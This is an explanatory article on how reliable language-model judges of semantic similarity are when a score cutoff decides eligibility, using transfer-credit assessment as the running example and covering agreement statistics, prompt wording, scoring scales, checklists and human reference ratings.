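# Language models as judges of semantic similarity when a cutoff decides eligibility

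## What a cutoff does to an uncertain score

Semantic similarity is the degree to which two texts mean the same thing, regardless of wording. Programs have estimated it for decades, first by counting shared words and later by using embedding models to turn each text into a long list of numbers and comparing the lists. A newer, more direct method is to ask a large language model. A user gives the model two texts and a question, such as how close the texts are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model writes a number. A judge is a language model used this way, together with its prompt and settings, and the number is its similarity score.

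Institutions often need a yes-or-no answer, which they can get by making a pair of texts eligible only if it scores at or above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, a score of 81 has the same result as a 99 and the opposite result from a 79. This matters mainly because the scores are inexact. The same judge may give the same two texts a 79 one day and an 81 the next.

### Credit for courses taken elsewhere

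Students who change universities usually want credit for courses they have already passed. Staff at the new university compare the learning outcomes of the two courses, which state what a student should be able to do by the end, and decide whether the old course can stand in for the new one. *Automating Transfer Credit Assessment in Student Mobility* (Chandrasekaran and Mago, 2021) proposed having a program make the comparison. It used an embedding model, so its results are weak evidence about today's language models, but the form of its rule is still useful to think with.

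Their program compares every outcome of the new university's course with every outcome of the old one. Closeness in meaning makes up 70% of each score, and the other 30% depends on whether the verbs call for the same level of skill (listing takes less skill than designing). An outcome counts as matched if its best score exceeds 65%. The program then applies a second cutoff, under which the student gets credit if at least half of the outcomes are matched.

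To check the rule, Chandrasekaran and Mago sent seven pairs of computer science courses to 14 professors, and five replied. The most lenient would have given credit for six of the courses and the strictest for one. The majority vote served as the reference label for checking the program. With the similarity cutoff at 65%, the program agreed with the majority on six of the seven pairs. At both 60% and 70%, it agreed on four.

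Seven pairs cannot establish that 65% is the right cutoff, particularly since the comparison of the three settings used the same seven pairs. But moving the cutoff five points in either direction changed at least two verdicts. Raising the cutoff by five points has the same effect as lowering every score by five, so the example also gives a rough idea of how an inconsistent judge could affect the students.

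Course matching has since grown. In *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026) worked with the State University of New York, again using embeddings, and found about 2.8 million new candidate course pairs above a similarity threshold of 0.547. Faculty and staff keep the final approval. NASH's *ai assisted credit mobility* describes a 2025–26 pilot of the matching tool CourseWise, intended for more than 120 US campuses.

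### Four questions inside the word "reliable"

If the university replaces the embedding model with a prompted judge, asking whether the judge is reliable raises at least four different questions. A judge can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Repeatability is how closely a judge's answers match when it receives the identical input again. Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes its most probable next word. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran one judge three times at that setting without changing anything between runs, and found different verdicts on about a fifth of the items.

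Prompt sensitivity is the change in a judge's answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into the prompts of seven models that were rating the quality of texts and images. None of the seven stayed consistent on every criterion. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with human raters only after it has passed this test, which seems the right order because a match with the human rating may be luck if a stray line break can change the score.

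A similarity score of 70 does not necessarily mean 70% overlap or a 70% chance that an expert would approve. In *Research on Different AI Approaches to Measuring Curricular Overlap Across University Programs*, Ramanauskaitė, Stefanovič and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, for the percentage similarity of master's courses at four European universities. The models' answers differed from the teachers' estimates by 31 points on average and never fell below 20%, although the teachers usually put the overlap at 10 to 20% and often saw none worth recording. For two courses in business analytics, the teacher estimated 50%, while the models gave 70% and 73%. A cutoff of 65 would have admitted that pair on either model's score and excluded it on the teacher's.

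Severity is a judge's consistent tendency to score low (severe) or, as here, high (lenient). Calibration is how well a score matches the observed rate of "eligible" reference labels. Both are largely separate from repeatability, since a judge can make the same systematic error on every run.

The five professors read the same outcomes but gave credit for anywhere from one course to six, so no judge could have agreed with all of them.

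### Correlation, kappa and alpha

Studies of judges mostly answer these questions with one of three coefficients, and the choice matters more than it may appear.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. A constant difference between the two sets does not affect it. *Normative Data of Dutch Idiomatic Expressions*, a study of how people rate idioms, repeats a standard illustration in which two teachers give different grades to the same essays, yet their grades correlate strongly. But a constant difference can change which pairs pass a cutoff. If one judge always scores ten points below another, their correlation is 1, yet with a cutoff of 80 they reach opposite verdicts on every pair that the higher judge scores between 80 and 89.

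Cohen's kappa works on verdicts. It starts from the share of cases on which two raters agree and then takes off what they would have reached by chance, given how often each of them uses each category:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) describes two experts who sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. They agreed on 23 recordings, or 70%. Given how often each expert used each category, they would have agreed on about 33% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.55.

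Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones. (Cronbach's alpha, common in reports on examinations, is a different statistic that measures how closely the questions of one test are related.) Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure chance-corrected agreement.

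Vanbelle and colleagues also distinguish agreement from reliability, two ideas that even specialists confuse. Agreement is how close repeated ratings of the same case are. Reliability is how well an instrument, despite its errors, distinguishes the cases in a particular population from one another. Reliability therefore depends on both the judge and the population, and it can rise or fall when the population changes even if the judge stays the same.

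### A judge with an error of four points

Suppose a judge scores pairs of courses from 0 to 100, and a university gives credit at 80 or above. The judge is unbiased, so its average score for each pair over many runs is the correct one. Scores from single runs are normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 4. This is a good judge by most standards, since about two thirds of its scores fall within four points of the correct score and 95% within eight.

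The chance that a pair passes on a given run, p, depends only on how many standard deviations its average score lies from the cutoff. Two independent runs disagree if the pair passes on one and fails on the other. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

| Average score of the pair | Passes on one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
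| 76 | 16% | 27% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 84 | 84% | 27% |
| 88 | 98% | 4% |
| 92 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

A pair with an average score of 84 deserves credit, but the judge refuses it in one run out of six. This is a false reject, the exclusion of a case that the reference label admits. A pair with an average of 76 produces the opposite error, a false accept, equally often. The last column shows the chance that only one of two students from the same course gets credit when the university runs the judge separately for each. For a pair with an average of 84, that chance is 27%.

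Rules with several cutoffs can make verdicts even less consistent. Suppose credit requires two outcomes to match, each with an average score of 84. If the errors are independent, both pass in 71% of runs, and two runs disagree 41% of the time. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three separate tests. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, but the estimated kappa between the overall pass/fail verdicts of two equivalent sittings was only 0.47. This is partly because only seven students failed, so a few changed verdicts have a large effect on kappa. The 2021 transfer rule is more forgiving because it requires only half of the outcomes to match. An outcome that falls below 65% changes the verdict only if the course has no matches to spare.

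### The same judge on two sets of applications

How often two runs of the judge give opposite verdicts over a year's applications depends on how the scores are distributed. The verdicts differ exactly when the cutoff falls between the two scores. With a standard deviation of 4, two runs on the same pair differ by about 4.5 points on average. If the pairs' average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance that a fixed cutoff falls between the two scores is about 4.5 in 100. If they are spread evenly from 70 to 90, the chance is about 4.5 in 20, or 22.4% after a small correction for the ends of the range.

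The correlation between runs also changes. It equals the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. The noise variance is 4², or 16, and true scores spread evenly over a width w have a variance of w²/12. That variance is 833 for the wide pool and 33 for the narrow one, so the correlation is 833/849, or about 0.98, for the wide pool and 33/49, or about 0.67, for the narrow one.

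| Pool of cases | Two runs disagree | Correlation between runs | Kappa between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 0 to 100 | 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Spread evenly over 70 to 90 | 22.4% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Both rows are for the same judge, but someone would probably adopt it after seeing only the first row and might well reject it after seeing only the second.

The university's situation is most likely closer to the second row, because students apply for credit with courses that resemble the ones they want credit for. The obvious mismatches that raise a correlation never reach the judge, whereas a test set of randomly drawn pairs contains many of them. In the New York data of Kwak and colleagues, officially matched courses had an average similarity of 0.869, and randomly drawn pairs of same-level courses averaged 0.321. Both averages are far from the threshold of 0.547, so good separation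 between the two groups is weak evidence about the disputed cases in between.

Real exams show the same dependence on the spread of scores. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* (Lahner, Schauber and colleagues, 2020) analysed 32 exams from three Swiss medical schools. Cronbach's alpha averaged a respectable 0.85, but reliability at the pass mark ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 under classical test theory. The exam with the widest spread of marks had 0.96 and the one with the narrowest had 0.56. Under item response theory, which models the difficulty of each question, the same two exams had 0.93 and 0.83. Both methods found higher reliability in the exam with the wider spread, but the difference was much smaller under item response theory.

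The evidence on language-model judges comes from related tasks rather than similarity scoring. Yorke had GPT-4.1 decide which of two answers was better, or call a tie, on 500 prompts. Across three runs with the same setup, the average result moved by about one point on a scale of 100, but 21.2% of prompts got a different verdict from one run to another (the flip rate). Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Verdicts changed for 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as a tie, compared with roughly 5% of those with the clearest winners.

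*Pinned and Still Unstable (2026)* reports a smaller trial in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. All ten verdicts were identical on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The flip rate of 6.4% over all pairs of runs averages these two very different groups. The overall winner was the same every time.

Some classifier-like judges return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text, which gives a measure of their confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two of them in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On six of the seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales, lower confidence went with more errors, measured against the human ratings. Because that result concerns errors, Yorke's finding that flips between runs cluster near ties is a better guide to which verdicts will flip.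 If similarity judges behave the same way around a cutoff, a university can tell in advance which verdicts are likely to flip and treat those in a review band around the cutoff as provisional.

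## Saying what counts as similar and writing the scoring prompt

Suppose two chemistry course descriptions are identical, except that one states that the course includes laboratory work and the other states that it does not. The pair deserves a very high score if the question is whether the courses cover the same subject, but a low score if the question is whether one can replace the other in a degree that requires laboratory work. The word "similar" fits both questions, so a university that asks only how similar two courses are has not told the model which one to answer.

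### Equivalence and relatedness

Relatedness covers any strong connection in meaning, including opposition. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "night" and "day", which are closely related but not very similar. The paper describes a yearly competition in which programs scored pairs of sentences for equivalence and the organisers compared the scores with human ratings.

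A score's usefulness depends partly on whether it measures similarity or relatedness. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast coffee and mug, which are related because people use them together, with coffee and beer, which are similar because both are drinks. They compared several measures with human ratings of 659 word pairs. One measure, based on the dictionary-like database WordNet, correlated at 0.62 with the similarity ratings and −0.37 with the relatedness ratings. Relatedness was more useful for finding documents on the same theme. Eligibility decisions usually need equivalence, at least on the points that matter to the decision.

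The competition's benchmarks use a six-level scale with full equivalence at the top. For most of the 2017 pairs, the organisers averaged ratings from five people without special training.

| Level | Relation between the two sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | A bird bathes in the sink; a birdie washes in a basin |
| 4 | Only unimportant details differ | Two boys play video games on a couch; two boys play a video game |
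| 3 | Important information differs or is missing | John says he is a witness and not a suspect; John says "he" is no longer a suspect |
| 2 | Some shared details, but not equivalent | They flew out of the nest in groups; they flew into it together |
| 1 | Same topic only | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys guitar music |
| 0 | Nothing in common | A dog runs through snow; a racing driver drives through mud |

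Two texts that share only a topic score 1 on this scale. For eligibility, the most useful cutoff is probably between 3 and 4, which depends on whether the differing details are important. The scale does not define "important" because that depends on the purpose, so whoever writes the prompt has to define it.

Programs in 2017 also had trouble with small differences near the top of the scale. On Spanish–English pairs made from image captions, the best program's correlation with human ratings was 0.83. On sentences paired with their machine translations, which had an average rating of 4.0, the best correlation was 0.34. The drop may be partly because a single person rated the translations and partly because the scores had a narrow spread. Current models are far stronger, but applications for credit resemble the translations more than the captions.

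### Similarity in a stated respect

A prompt can also name the respect in which the texts should match. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) uses a dataset in which each pair of sentences has a rating for each of two stated conditions. The same pair can get a 5 under one condition and a 1 under the other.

Naming the aspect to compare helps only if people interpret it the same way. Many conditions in the dataset concerned a number, such as the number of people in a scene. If one sentence mentions two people and the other three, one rater may give a high score because the numbers are close, and another a low score because they are unequal. Zhang and colleagues resolved this with a written rule that equal numbers score high and different numbers score low. Other conditions named a thing, such as "the climber", without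 saying what about it to compare. Another asked about the colour of a bull when one of the sentences gave no colour.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conditions and then trained a small scoring model on them. With carefully checked human ratings, the new wording raised the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.67. On a larger training set with the original ratings, new wording alone made no difference. Of 300 original ratings checked, 23% were inaccurate.

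Credit transfer raises a further problem because similarity is symmetric, while whether one course can replace another depends on the direction. A year-long statistics course may teach everything in a one-term course and much more. The two differ in important ways, so they might get a 3 on the benchmark scale. Yet a student who passed the long course should get credit for the short one, but not the other way around. It is better to ask the judge how much of the required course's content the completed course covers.

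### Four prompts for the same documents

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested how much the definition in the prompt matters. They copied Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences and changed one sentence in each copy by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name or date. Their main experiment covers seven models, but they compared prompts only on Google's open-weight Gemma 4, using the same documents for each prompt.

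Their standard prompt defines semantic similarity by underlying concepts and ideas rather than wording, and describes four scoring bands, with 76–100 for texts with identical or nearly identical meaning. The band descriptions put much weight on shared subject matter. A second prompt keeps the definition and drops the bands. The third converts the six benchmark levels to a 0–100 scale, where level 3 becomes 50–66, level 4 67–83 and level 5 84–100. With the fourth prompt, the model lists the facts in each document and a program computes the score.

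| Prompt | Mean score with one sentence negated | That mean against a cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition with four bands | 81 | Passes |
| Definition without bands | 91 | Passes |
| Adapted benchmark scale | 64 | Fails |
| Extracted facts | 47 to 51 (range of the means for the three kinds of change) | Fails |

Switching between the second and third prompts changes the mean score by 27 points. The prompts define similarity differently, and a good judge should respond to that, so this change is not prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. However, a cutoff of 80 has no fixed meaning until the prompt is written.

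A university needs to count the scores on each side of its cutoff, because the means in the last column don't show what share of documents would pass. A mean of 81 could come from every pair scoring 81, in which case all would pass, or from half scoring 98 and half scoring 64, in which case only half would. If scores are whole numbers, a mean of 81 could go with any pass share from about 10% to 100%.

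Under all three prompts that have Gemma write the score itself, negation lowered the score most and swapping "and" and "or" lowered it least. Removing the bands, however, cut the gap between these two effects from 15 points to 7, and cut the extra penalty for a negation early in the document from 6.0 points to 0.9.

A careful definition did not guarantee strict scoring either. Gemma rated 75% of the "and"/"or" swaps as completely equivalent, the top level of the adapted benchmark scale. In a course description, such a swap can change a requirement from calculus and statistics to calculus or statistics.

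For the chemistry courses, the benchmark scale looks like the better starting point because it lowered Gemma's scores most when a sentence denied what the other text stated. Other models may respond differently. Aksoy and colleagues did not try to find the correct prompt, and their comparison cannot identify one.

### Comparing a text with itself

The fourth prompt was an attempt to make the score more objective. For each document separately, Gemma extracts triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the course; requires; calculus). A program then computes the overlap between the two sets:

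score = 100 × (triples in both sets) / (triples in either set)

To check the method, Aksoy and colleagues compared documents with themselves. Under three of the four prompts, identical documents scored 100 more than 99% of the time. Under the triples prompt, they averaged 58, and over a third scored below 50. With that prompt, pairs containing an altered document outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the alterations had no effect.

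Identical documents scored below 100 because Gemma often extracted different triples from the same text on different passes, and the program counted only exact matches. One sentence about the christening of a ship, the Stork, scored 33 against itself because the subject of one triple was "Stork" on one pass and "the half-built sloop" on the other. Even a few mismatches lower the score considerably. If each pass finds ten triples and eight of them match, there are twelve different triples in all, and the score is 8/12, or 67. Longer documents have more triples to mismatch, and the average score for identical documents fell from 71 for those of up to three sentences to 53 for those of 14 or more. Less random output or more lenient matching might help, but Aksoy and colleagues did not test either.

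The first test of any scoring procedure should be to compare texts with themselves, which is inexpensive and needs no human ratings. The texts should be as long as the real ones, since a procedure may work on single sentences and fail on full course descriptions. If identical texts do not reliably clear the cutoff, there is no point in testing anything subtler. A judge that gives every pair 100 would pass this test, so a second batch should contain pairs that the institution would certainly reject, including some whose texts explicitly contradict each other.

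### Scores that pile up

Judges asked to score from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the whole numbers. The standard prompt of Aksoy and colleagues divides the scale into bands that meet at 25/26, 50/51 and 75/76. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored documents with a negated sentence in its original context, 78% of its scores were one of these six numbers.

A cutoff at such an edge is fragile because, if many scores are 75 or 76, a one-point change in the judge's scores or the cutoff can reverse a large share of the verdicts. Gemma's scores clustered similarly under the adapted benchmark scale, with nearly half of the negated documents scoring exactly 66. Raising the cutoff from 66 to 67 would change all of those documents from eligible to ineligible.

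Moving the cutoff to an empty part of the scale makes small errors less harmful, but it can make the rule harder to justify. On the adapted scale, 67 is where differences stop being important, whereas 80 falls in the middle of level 4 and separates pairs that fit the same description. If the level is what matters, it seems better to ask the judge for a level from 0 to 5 and have a person review pairs at the levels next to the cutoff.

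Scores also cluster without bands. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that models scoring from 0 to 100 often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Training text may be one reason, since "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent" in one large collection. If the provider reveals the probability of each possible score, a user can take the average weighted by probability instead of the most likely score. This gives finer scores, and the paper cites evidence that they are also more accurate.

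*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from the grading of legal essays, which is a different task from similarity scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use half-point steps, yet all 15 of its scores on one set of Thai bar-exam answers were either 3.5 or 7.5. Counting the scores would have revealed this clustering, but reading the model's written explanations would not have, because they were coherent legal analyses.

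### The length of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the two groups' average scores using intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

| Scale | Agreement on all six tasks | Agreement on sentence similarity |
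|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–100 did best on the task closest to the one here. That result comes from 25 sentence pairs, and the differences are small. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compares ranges of numbers rather than numbers of steps.

*PersistBench* (2026) reports a test in which three judges used whole-number scales to rate chatbot answers for misuse of stored memories. All three agreed exactly on 40% of 30 samples with a five-level scale and on 13% with a ten-level scale. But exact agreement is harder with more levels, and the gap narrowed to 70% versus 63% when the levels were grouped into broader categories.

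The stronger evidence concerns changing scales partway. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the grades to a common 100-point range. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the grades differed by more than ten points from the grade on the 0–5 scale. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The figure was far higher for unusual ranges, and was 81.5% for a scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

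*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found a comparable effect when five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds, and detailed scoring criteria did not reduce this. Toxicity scores moved most. Similarity scores may also be among the more sensitive ones because similarity, like toxicity, runs from none to a great deal, while political leaning and sentiment run between opposite poles.

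The evidence suggests choosing an ordinary scale early and keeping it, because a cutoff of 80 out of 100 may not admit the same pairs as a cutoff of 4 out of 5. It doesn't identify one best scale length.

### Reasoning before the score

A prompt can have the judge write out its comparison before it gives a score, and many current models can also reason at length before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models judged more accurately with such reasoning, scoring 84.5 on a multilingual test compared with 75.6 without it.

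The benefit of having a judge reason depends on the model and the task. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation, but on hard cases the strongest models stayed as consistent or improved. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of images and text, also found that smaller models benefited more. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps most when a judge has to verify something step by step, as in mathematics or code, and can do harm when it introduces irrelevant considerations.

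These experiments did not measure similarity scores. Checking a course description against a list of outcomes is a kind of verification, so reasoning will probably help more with that than with forming an overall impression. Jo and colleagues also found that more reasoning made the scores of open-weight models less dependent on the scale, which is another reason to try it. A university could have the judge list missing and contradictory content before giving the score, and compare the results with those from a prompt that asks only for the score.

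### One overall score or a checklist

Instead of giving a single score, the judge can check a list of required elements one by one. This can make judges agree more. When *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced free scoring of biomedical answers with a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation between different judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, those judges were all models, so the increase is little evidence of agreement with experts.

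A judge's accuracy can depend on which text its checklist comes from. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well models decide whether a reference text supports an answer fully, partly or not at all. On questions where partial answers left out half of the reference content, three judges were right 70% to 85% of the time with an overall assessment. They were right 87% to 98% of the time when they checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, though this meant processing just under 30% more text. Checking each claim in the answer did worst, at 55% to 78%, because a list of those claims contains nothing about what the answer omits. It did well, however, when wrong answers contradicted the reference. On a small sample that Zhang labelled by a looser standard, which tolerated some omissions, the three methods ranked in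 the opposite order, but only a few cases separated them.

For credit transfer, this favours a checklist built from the outcomes of the required course, with a separate question about contradictions. But a checklist can be far too strict. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested checklists on security reports with known flaws. A report had to satisfy every item to pass. With lists written by a person, 96% to 100% of the correct reports passed, depending on the judge. With lists written by a model, at most about 4% passed, mainly because the lists included requirements that were not part of the task.

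Even with reasonable items, errors add up, as they do in rules with several cutoffs. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good cases, independently of the others, only about 60% of good cases (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. Allowing one failed item raises this to 91% but also admits some cases that lack one requirement.

The same cutoff on an overall score can be much stricter with one model than with another. When Asgari and colleagues used a general scale from 1 to 5 and accepted only reports with a 5, three Claude models passed 12.5%, 56% and 79% of the correct reports. The three models nearly agreed when they used the checklists. But on a set of answers that people had judged faithful to their sources, a judge using ten general checks passed only 41%, compared with 81% when it gave a single free verdict. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed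 75%.

A compromise of that kind also did well in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which compared judges' choices between two answers with those of experts. For summaries, showing the judge the whole checklist but asking for one verdict worked best, raising kappa from 0.61 to 0.68. For generated content, separate checks followed by an overall verdict worked best, raising kappa from 0.49 to 0.79.

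A checklist seems the better choice when the eligibility rule already consists of separate requirements, as with course outcomes. It also shows a refused student which outcomes the judge found missing. Staff should write the items themselves, remove any that the rule does not require, and decide how many a student may miss. If the rule calls for an overall impression, the same items can guide a single score.

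## Measuring how far people agree

To check a judge's verdicts, a university needs a set of verdicts that it trusts more. No instrument measures the true similarity of two courses, so the reference labels have to come from people who read the same texts. These readers will disagree about some pairs, as the five professors did about transfer credit. How often they disagree, and on which pairs, limits what the university can expect of the judge.

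### Collecting the reference ratings

Each pair needs several raters who cannot see one another's ratings or the judge's score. Three is a sensible minimum, since two raters who disagree leave no majority. Ideally, the raters are the staff who would otherwise make the decision. The main burden is the time this takes them. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts grade 50 model-written answers to Swiss law-exam questions, which took each expert about ten hours.

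It helps to ask each rater for both a score on the judge's scale and a separate verdict on whether the pair should be eligible, because two people can both give a 70 and mean different things by it. The verdicts supply the reference label, and the scores show how far apart the raters were.

The university should keep every individual rating, because an average doesn't show how far the raters disagreed. Almost all published similarity benchmarks contain only averages. To show how far people disagree about pairs from a standard English benchmark, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had to ask 15 researchers to rate the pairs again for *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*.

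Training raters is useful, but it can remove real disagreement. For their own dataset, Wang and colleagues gave raters practice pairs and kept only the raters who came within half a point of the established score at least 75% of the time. They used pairs on which people agree, which seems right, because a rater who misses the score on such a pair is probably careless or has misread the scale. On a disputed pair, a rater who departs from the average may have a different and defensible standard.

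The sample should contain many pairs near the cutoff. If the university hasn't fixed the cutoff yet, a trial run of the judge will show roughly which pairs are close. Suppose 300 of a year's 2,000 course pairs score within ten points of the likely cutoff. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 15 of them. A better sample would have 70 close pairs and 30 others, because the judge may also be badly wrong about some pairs far from the cutoff. The university then has to weight the results by each group's share of the year's pairs. If raters disagree on 40% of the close pairs and 5% of the others, they disagree on about 30 of the 100 sampled pairs, but the rate for the whole year is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 10%.

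### Turning similarity ratings into verdicts

Wang and colleagues' USTS dataset has the most direct evidence on how people rate similarity. Four trained raters scored 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences on the 0 to 5 scale described earlier. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.74. The standard deviation of the four scores was above 0.5 for 40.5% of the sentence pairs.

Wang and colleagues chose pairs to provoke disagreement, so these figures do not describe ordinary sentences. Some pairs came from talks, and two programs had scored them very differently. Others came from an earlier dataset whose raters had disagreed about how the two sentences were logically related, and others used nearly the same words with different meanings. In two small biomedical collections, the standard deviation exceeded 0.5 on only 9% and 11% of pairs. The lower figures are probably a better guide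 to all the applications a university receives in a year, and the higher one to those near the cutoff.

The correlation of 0.74 also somewhat overstates how far people agree. Within the three groups of pairs, the correlations were 0.48, 0.61 and 0.49. The combined set has a wider spread of scores, which raises the correlation.

However, some of the disagreement arose by chance because the panel was small. Wang and colleagues had 15 new people rate the 6,051 pairs whose first four ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5. The average standard deviation on those pairs was 0.76 among the first four raters and 0.42 among the new ones. A drop like this is expected when pairs are selected because a few people happened to disagree about them. The first four raters had also tended to give higher scores. In a smaller trial, the average score took about 15 raters to stabilize on disputed pairs, but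 only four on undisputed ones.

People agree about a pair's eligibility when their scores fall on the same side of the cutoff. The scores from the 15 researchers who rated the English pairs can be turned into verdicts at different cutoffs.

| Pair | Average | Accept at 2.0 | Accept at 3.0 | Accept at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya Supreme Court upholds election result; the same with "SC" | 4.9 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
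| A man carries a canoe with a dog; a dog carries a man in a canoe | 1.7 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Someone is grating a carrot; a woman is grating an orange food | 2.4 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The canoe pair got scores from 0 to 3.5. A cutoff of 2.0 splits the raters almost evenly, and two raters picked at random would reach opposite verdicts 53% of the time. Judged by its average of 1.7 alone, the pair looks like a plain rejection. At a cutoff of 4.0, the disagreement doesn't affect the outcome because every rater rejects the pair.

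If a university drew three of these 15 people as its panel and set the cutoff at 2.0, the majority would accept the canoe pair 45% of the time. The reference label would depend mostly on who happened to be on the panel, so it would be unfair to count a mismatch with that label as the judge's error. A larger panel would not help much, because opinion is divided. It is better to record the split and report the judge's results separately for pairs the raters agreed on and pairs they did not.

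A score can still be wrong when people disagree. A similarity program of the time gave the canoe pair 4.3, higher than any of the 15 people did.

A university also has to decide whether to average the scores before applying the cutoff, or to apply the cutoff to each score and then take a vote. Wang and colleagues give an example of two pairs, each with five ratings that average 3.0. The first pair gets five 3s, and the second gets one 1 and four 3.5s. With a cutoff of 3.5, averaging rejects both pairs, while a vote rejects the first by five to none and accepts the second by four to one. Voting seems the better basis for a reference label, since one extreme score cannot outweigh the other four.

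### A missing citation in the Thai bar examination

The ratings of most disputed pairs in USTS formed one broad group, and fewer than one pair in ten had a second distinct cluster. By contrast, the examiners grading legal essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) split into two groups for an easily identified reason. They were not scoring similarity, but they did have an official answer to compare each essay with.

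Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 candidate answers. All the graders received the question, the official grading regulation and the official answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three models the researchers had selected beforehand: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The gap came from one of the three exam questions. On the other two together, alpha was 0.75 in both groups. On this question, it was 0.68 among the models and −0.34 among the examiners, who agreed less than chance would predict. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that the official answer treats as decisive. Examiner A gave their answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8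 points for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing.

None of the 26 models reproduced examiner A's reading. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with scores of 1 and 0.5 on two of the answers but 5.5 on the third. Each of the three selected models noticed the omission, naming the missing section in its explanation of every disputed answer.

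The dispute was therefore about what the rule requires. More raters or a better model cannot settle that, but the Bar Council could by adding a sentence to the regulation. A university's rule has the same kind of gap if it does not specify whether a course that lacks one required outcome can still count. Finding such gaps early may be more useful to the university than the agreement figure.

Agreement on scores also differs from agreement on verdicts. Candidates usually need about half marks to pass a session of the exam. The result below comes from applying cutoffs around that level to the published scores for each answer.

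| Cutoff | All three examiners give the same verdict | All three selected models give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 5 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 6 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

At a cutoff of 5, the examiners were unanimous more often than the models, although the examiners' alpha was less than half the models'. A six-point gap between two examiners lowers alpha a great deal, but it changes no more verdicts than a one-point gap that crosses the cutoff. The models' scores fell on both sides of the cutoff for several answers, with one model giving a 4 or 4.5 and another a 5.5.

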